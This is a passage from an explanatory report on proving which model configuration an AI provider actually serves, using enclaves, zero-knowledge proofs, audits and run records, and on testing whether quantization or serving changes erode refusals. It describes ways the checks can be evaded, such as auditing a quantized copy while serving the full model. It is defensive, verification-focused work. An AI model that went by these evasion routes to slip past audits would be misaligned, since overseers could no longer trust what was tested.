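Song chose the default to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model or fewer bits, changes that affect most of the computation. When Song secretly quantized Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits, 68% of the computation fell outside the permitted error. This rose to 100% under the system's stricter accounting, which also counts work that depends on a faulty step. The guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to the output. A refusal can depend on a single token, so the default is much better at detecting a cheap substitute than a targeted change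 in safety behaviour.

An honest provider can fail verification if its settings don't match its commitment. PyTorch's default settings let some matrix multiplications round intermediate sums to BF16. With those settings, 2,268 of 3,024 results for two types of operation in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the permitted error. With the more precise setting, Song found no false rejections in 249,384 checks of that model. The required precision reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%.

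The table gives the times for complete answers. The run with 315 samples used a slower GPU and an earlier version of the software.

| Model | Samples | Total time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | 3,878 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 150 MB |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | 570 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 8 MB |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 273 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 8 MB |

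The run with 153 samples gives a weaker guarantee, and the run with six samples only shows that the software works on a larger model. Song also reports a proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B that took 1.49 seconds, but it covered one component, revealed some of the weights and did not link the calculation to the answer a user received. So in this system, complete proofs that keep the weights secret remain limited to small models.

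The 570-second proof took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song suggests proving at most about 1% of answers, which would still roughly double the provider's total computation. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, verified much of the underlying theory but did not verify that the software implements it correctly.

### What each method requires

| Method | What outsiders must trust | What the evidence shows | Extra cost |
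|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The chip makers and the attested software | The expected software loaded the expected weights | 1% to 3% of throughput, if well configured |
| Deterministic re-execution | Holders of two thirds of the stake, and enclaves | Other machines got exactly the same answer | 1.8% more time, plus reruns for each challenge |
| Audited logit distances | The chip maker, in the prototype | Audited answers stayed close to the committed model | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times the inference time per audit |
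| Proof of every step | Cryptographic assumptions | An integer version of the model produced exactly this answer | 41 to 50 times the inference time for Sable |
| Proof of random samples | Cryptographic assumptions | Less than half of the computation was wrong, by default | About 103 times the inference time per proved answer |

For a large closed model, secure hardware is currently the most practical way for a provider to prove what it ran for every answer. Cryptographic proofs require less trust, but they take so much computation that they are practical only for occasional audits or especially important answers.

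### Tying the proof to a safety test

All these methods link an answer to a configuration, but none shows that the configuration is safe. To rely on a safety test, a user also needs evidence that the testers ran the configuration with the same identifier. Song's identifier changes when the provider changes the weights or a hidden prompt, so users could see that an earlier test no longer applied. Other models in the service, such as classifiers that block or redirect requests, would need their own identifiers.

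*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that links a model's test result to the answers the model later gives users. The provider and an auditor send the encrypted model and the encrypted test to an enclave. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement containing the result and hashes of the model, the test program and the test data, and publishes the statement in a public log. Later, the enclave that serves users loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the log, and signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the test result.

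The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts from each. It generated 1.84 tokens per second on CPUs, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A 16-bit version on a GPU without an enclave generated 202 tokens per second, at $0.12 per 100,000. Most of the slowdown and extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Asad and Grunseid's later results suggest that GPU enclaves would remove much of both.

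A larger problem is that the design lets a provider audit a quantized copy and serve the full model. The enclave can certify that it made the copy from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues treat this as evidence that the audit is a valid approximation. In their test, toxic output was similar, at 2.4% for the quantized model and 2.6% for the 16-bit one. But Kadadekar found 4-bit versions that had lost more than half of their refusals, so knowing where a copy came from doesn't show that it behaves like the original. The audit is much stronger evidence of the served model's behavior if the tested and served models have the same hash.

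Trask and colleagues have since tested a commercial closed model in an enclave. With the nonprofit AVERI and the benchmark organisation MLCommons, Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model on its own private prompts. The main aim was secrecy. The enclave kept Google from seeing the prompts and training on them, and kept the testers from copying the weights. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only the old GPT-2 model and five test items.

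The testers still largely had to trust Google, because they could not inspect all its software or independently rebuild the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. The enclave shut down after the test, and the paper describes no way to confirm that the model Google serves to the public uses the tested weights. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

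Cryptography might eventually replace the enclave in such tests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof that committed weights reach a stated score on a public set of texts. A proof for a safety test would also have to cover how the model generated its answers and how the testers judged them.

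## What should be tested and recorded before and after release?

A matching hash can show that users get the same model that testers examined. That helps only if the testers examined the configuration the developer meant to release and recorded how they did it. Papers by Kadadekar and a book by Verma, all from 2026, together describe most of a procedure for such testing. The developer records the exact configuration, then runs the same safety and capability tests on it and on the baseline, the configuration that produced the earlier results. Someone reads the answers whose labels changed. The developer repeats the comparison after every change to the model or its serving stack.

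### Recording the configuration

Verma recommends that the testing software create a four-part run record when a test starts and complete it when the test ends.

| Part of the record | Main contents | Example of a difference it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers evaluated | Exact versions of the weights and tokenizer, hashes of the chat template and test items | vLLM's prompts for Kimi K2 lacked the marker that starts a reply |
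| Software and hardware | Engine version, GPU driver, number and arrangement of GPUs | An A100 and an H100 give different text for the same prompt |
| How the engine computed | Number formats, quantization method, kernels, caching, batching, sampling settings | Two cache formats, both called FP8, removed 30.3% and 7.1% of a model's refusals |
| How the testers scored the answers | Scoring program and its version, exclusion rules, any AI judge and its prompt | Two ways of counting refusals differed by 65 points for one model |

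The record should identify the exact version of the model tested, because the files behind a model's name can change. In Verma's scheme, automatic checks reject a run if its record uses a version label that can change, such as "main", omits the version of the scoring program or contains a hash that matches no file. For a quantized model, the record should also include the details that a label such as "INT4" leaves out.

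Small choices in the second half of the table can matter as much as the weights. When Verma changed only the attention kernels inside one engine, the text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. In another experiment, Verma used three programs to score the same saved Qwen3-8B answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems. Each program looked for the final answer in a different way, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

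A run record lets another team repeat a test under the same conditions, but it doesn't guarantee the same text. To guarantee that, the team would also need the order in which requests arrived, the requests in each batch and the contents of the cache. Verma calls this larger collection a replay bundle. Keeping a run record takes almost no computing time, unlike running deterministic kernels.

The record also helps when something goes wrong in the surrounding software. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026 attackers published a release of LiteLLM, a package used in many AI systems, with a backdoor that stole cloud credentials from the machines that ran it. An operator who recorded exact package versions can quickly check whether they ran that release.

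### Comparing the two configurations

Kadadekar recommends "exact-stack validation", which means testing refusals on the model, kernels and batch settings that will serve users. The test includes ordinary questions as well as harmful requests. If a change flips 1% of refusals and 1% of answers to ordinary questions, it has probably made the model less stable in general. If it flips 1% of refusals but only 0.1% of answers to ordinary questions, it affects refusals in particular.

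A test of batching also needs requests that actually run in the same batch. Sending them at the same moment doesn't guarantee this, so Kadadekar repeated part of the test with batches he had assembled himself. The results agreed with those from simultaneous requests 99.4% of the time, which suggests that the simpler method was adequate on his system.

To decide whether a change made the model worse, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact one-sided McNemar test. This uses only the items whose labels changed. Let b be the number that got worse and c the number that got better. If the change had no overall effect, each of these b + c items would be equally likely to move in either direction, so the chance of seeing at least b of them get worse is

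p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b + c. The direction of the changes matters because a large number of flips doesn't prove that the model got worse. According to the paper, flips often occur even when nobody has optimised the model.

Many tests are too small to detect the effect they are meant to measure. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons between quantized and full-precision models routinely have this problem, and proposes that researchers state, before running a test, the smallest effect it could detect. Otherwise "no significant difference" may only mean the test had too few items.

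Someone then has to read the changed answers, because automatic scoring mislabelled most of the ones Kadadekar checked. That person should not know which configuration produced each answer. Kadadekar similarly showed the AI judge only the prompt and the answer in his test of mixed batches. A sample of the unchanged items is also worth reading, because a scoring program that mislabels both answers in the same way will hide a real flip.

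### The order of the tests

Kadadekar recommends testing quantization first, then batching, then the effect of other users' requests in the same batch. Quantization had by far the largest effect in his experiments, so a developer who starts with batching may spend time on a version that later fails the quantization test. Changing the number format usually changes the kernels too, so the developer would have to repeat the batching test.

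Quality tests can't show which versions need a safety test, because they would have missed the nine hidden dangers that Kadadekar found. He therefore recommends testing every version for both quality and safety.

An average over many models can make the shortcut look better than it is. Suppose large models have higher quality scores and refuse more often than small ones. Quality and refusals then seem to rise together across all the models, even if quantizing each model raises its quality score and lowers its refusals. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A developer deciding whether to release one quantized model needs to know how quantization changed that model.

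### A release decision with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has evaluated a model in BF16 and wants to serve a 4-bit or an 8-bit version. Before testing, the developer decides to reject any version whose refusal rate may have fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points. The developer then runs each version on 2,000 harmful requests and 2,000 ordinary problems with greedy decoding.

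The BF16 model solves 1,500 of the ordinary problems, the 4-bit version 1,494 and the 8-bit version 1,499. If the developer tested only quality, it would choose the 4-bit version, which scores nearly as well as the others and needs the least memory.

Automatic scoring finds 90 changed labels for the 4-bit version on the harmful requests, and a reader confirms 60 of them. The table shows the confirmed changes for both versions.

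| Version | Refused before, complies now | Complied before, refuses now | Net loss of refusals | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 48 | 12 | 1.8 points | 1.2 to 2.4 points |
| 8-bit | 5 | 4 | 0.05 points | −0.2 to 0.3 points |

For the 4-bit version, the McNemar test gives a probability of about 1.6 in a million that chance alone would produce such a lopsided result. The whole interval also lies above the 0.5-point limit, so the developer rejects this version.

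The interval for the 8-bit version lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5 points. Checking whether an interval falls within set limits is an equivalence test, often called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". It is used to determine whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test is used to look for evidence of any difference. The developer has to set the limit before seeing the results, because after seeing a loss of 1.8 points they might be tempted to set it at 2.

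The developer next runs the 8-bit version on the real servers with the public system prompt and the batch sizes expected at busy times. Two more labels differ from the BF16 baseline, one in each direction, so the net loss stays at 0.05 points. The upper limit stays at about 0.3.

The average is acceptable, but six requests that the BF16 model refused now get an answer. Suppose five of the answers are vague and the sixth gives usable instructions for making a poison. The developer should not release the model based on the average alone. It could write 300 similar requests and test both configurations again. If none flips, the flip rate for requests of this kind is probably below 1%, and the developer can decide whether that is low enough for requests about poisons. If the public service samples at a temperature above 0, the developer also has to collect several answers to each request from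 both configurations.

### What developers disclose

Researchers often don't publish basic details of how they ran their models. Pape and colleagues screened roughly 35,000 machine-learning papers and found 9,018 that ran language models locally. A third of the code repositories released with those papers listed no software dependencies, according to Verma's summary of the survey.

Companies usually publish safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Several developers have each disclosed one part of what should be recorded. OpenAI says it compared GPT-5.6 with recent snapshots of older models, DeepSeek and the developer of the Beam model report number formats, and Moonshot AI publishes sampling settings.

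To apply a published refusal rate to a public service, a reader needs to know which checkpoint (saved version of the weights), number format and system prompt the developer tested, whether any safety classifiers were on, and what the developer changed between the test and the release. A short statement could cover most of this, such as this invented example: "We tested the release checkpoint in FP8 with the public system prompt and no classifiers. We later updated the engine and repeated the refusal tests."

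Even a complete system card describes the service at only one point in time. Customers could use a public log with a dated entry for each change to decide when to repeat their own tests.

### What official documents ask for

The closest official match to this procedure comes from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version engineers have converted and optimised for the hardware it will run on. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets objectives for companies seeking approval.

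| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| IMP-04 | Ensure that any conversion or optimisation is "identified and validated for its impact on the model behaviour and performance" |
| IMP-06 | Verify that these changes have "not adversely altered the defined model properties" |
| IMP-07 | Identify the differences between the training platform and the one used for verification, and assess "their possible impact" |
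| IMP-08 | Evaluate "the performance of the inference model based on the test data set" |

The company must also decide in advance how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour, the company must return to the learning stage and verify the model there. The company can skip the analysis of platform differences if it does the complete verification with the inference model on its final hardware. Kadadekar's exact-stack test follows the same logic. Another objective, CM-01, is to have version control, change control and reproducibility.

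EASA's text would need additions before it could be applied to a chatbot. Issue 02 covers machine learning, including deep learning, but leaves large language models for later. It also notes that existing guidance on aircraft hardware doesn't account for some GPU features, such as "non-deterministic pipelining", and that GPUs will need their own guidance.

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance, but EASA is now working on binding rules and a wider version of the guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but a paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference lists only the first. EASA (2026) published the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on June 3, 2026, and accepted comments until August 12.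 Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. An industry standard for AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026).

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is a "voluntary tool" for complying with the AI Act, according to a statement by its drafters published by the Future of Life Institute. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle", and companies that sign it recognise the importance of "continuously assessing" whether their safeguards work. Both statements support retesting a model after its developer quantizes it or changes its serving engine, but they come from the chapter's general principles and don't mention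 number formats or serving software.

A company can choose another way to comply with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and that the European Commission's enforcement would begin a year later. Enforcement can include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments on the first public draft until March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST (2026) opened a newer draft, NIST AI 200-2, for comment and asked for views from people who run evaluations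 and people who use the reports, such as those who buy AI systems for their organisations.

An international network of government AI institutes also published a best-practice document in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). It explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests, and refers readers elsewhere for guidance on testing agents. A developer who follows it closely may run better benchmarks but still have no official method for checking whether quantization changed the model's refusals.

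### Can developers afford to test every configuration?

The number of possible configurations grows quickly. Three number formats, three types of GPU, four ranges of batch size, two engine versions and a cache that can be on or off make 144 combinations. With 4,000 prompts for each, as in the invented example, a developer would need 576,000 answers to test them all for every release.

Most of those combinations never serve anyone, though. An operator that uses five of them needs 20,000 answers. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, ran about 1,200 prompts on each of 51 configurations, or roughly 61,000 answers. His models were small, and the largest models need far more computation per answer, but a company that serves millions of people can still run automatic tests of this size. Weeks of work by human experts are harder to repeat, but a paired test can show whether the original findings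 still apply.

Testing one change at a time would need even fewer runs, but it can miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. In Patodiya's tests, for instance, caching changed more than twice as many of an agent's tasks with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights. The final test therefore has to include all the changes together.

#### Screening tests

A quick screening test could show which versions need a full safety test. Kadadekar's version compares the wording of a quantized model's refusals with the baseline's. It measures four things: how many refusals share the most common opening, how many openings are unique, how evenly the openings are distributed, and how long the refusals are. The score is

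score = Σ w_i × φ_i

where φ_i is the size of the change in each measure, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w_i is a weight based on how closely that measure tracked the loss of refusals. A version that scores 0.10 or more goes on to the full test.

The score cleared about half of the quantized versions and flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous ones, even when Kadadekar left out each version in turn and recalculated the weights from the other 44. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could still be as low as 72%. The share of unique openings alone flagged nine of the ten, so the combined score may add little.

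The screen also saves less than it appears to. The score depends on the wording of refusals, so the developer still has to send the model harmful requests and collect its answers. The screen saves only the labelling and the other safety tests. Kadadekar warns that a low score does not certify a model as safe, and that anyone using the score on different software must recalibrate it first.

A simpler way to screen for batching effects is to have a program count the texts that change, which doesn't require judging whether any of them is harmful. Across Kadadekar's 15 models, those with more changed texts tended to have more changed refusals. Fifteen models is a small sample, so the count is better for deciding which model to test first than for deciding to skip one.

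#### Matching the effort to the risk

EASA suggests that the amount of testing should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need formal approval. Applied to language models, this principle would require more evidence for an agent that acts alone than for a program whose drafts an editor reads.

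The developer should repeat the full paired test after changing the number format, chat template or system prompt, because each can change many answers in the same direction. After a GPU driver update, the developer could first compare the text of a few hundred answers and run the full test only if more of them changed than differ between two runs of the old configuration. This would save time, but it works only if the developer knows what changed. For example, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic in August 2025 sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

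#### Sampling live traffic

Tests before release can't find faults that begin afterwards. Cesarano and Monperrus note that AI systems tend to get worse without crashing, while ordinary monitoring mostly tracks response times and error rates. A developer could instead compare the answers to a small random sample of live requests with those of a reference implementation.

Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and the developer checks one in 10,000. Checking these 10,000 requests adds about 0.01% to the computation. If a routing fault affects 0.8% of traffic, about 80 of the sampled requests will have gone to the wrong servers. Privacy rules may prevent staff from reading these conversations, but a program can compare token probabilities without showing anyone the text.

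Live traffic is much less useful for measuring refusals. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the daily sample will contain about one. The developer therefore also has to send known harmful requests through the public product, using the same settings as a customer. It also has to send them directly to each group of servers, because an overall average could hide one faulty group. Sending 2,000 of these requests every day would add 0.002% to the traffic in this example.
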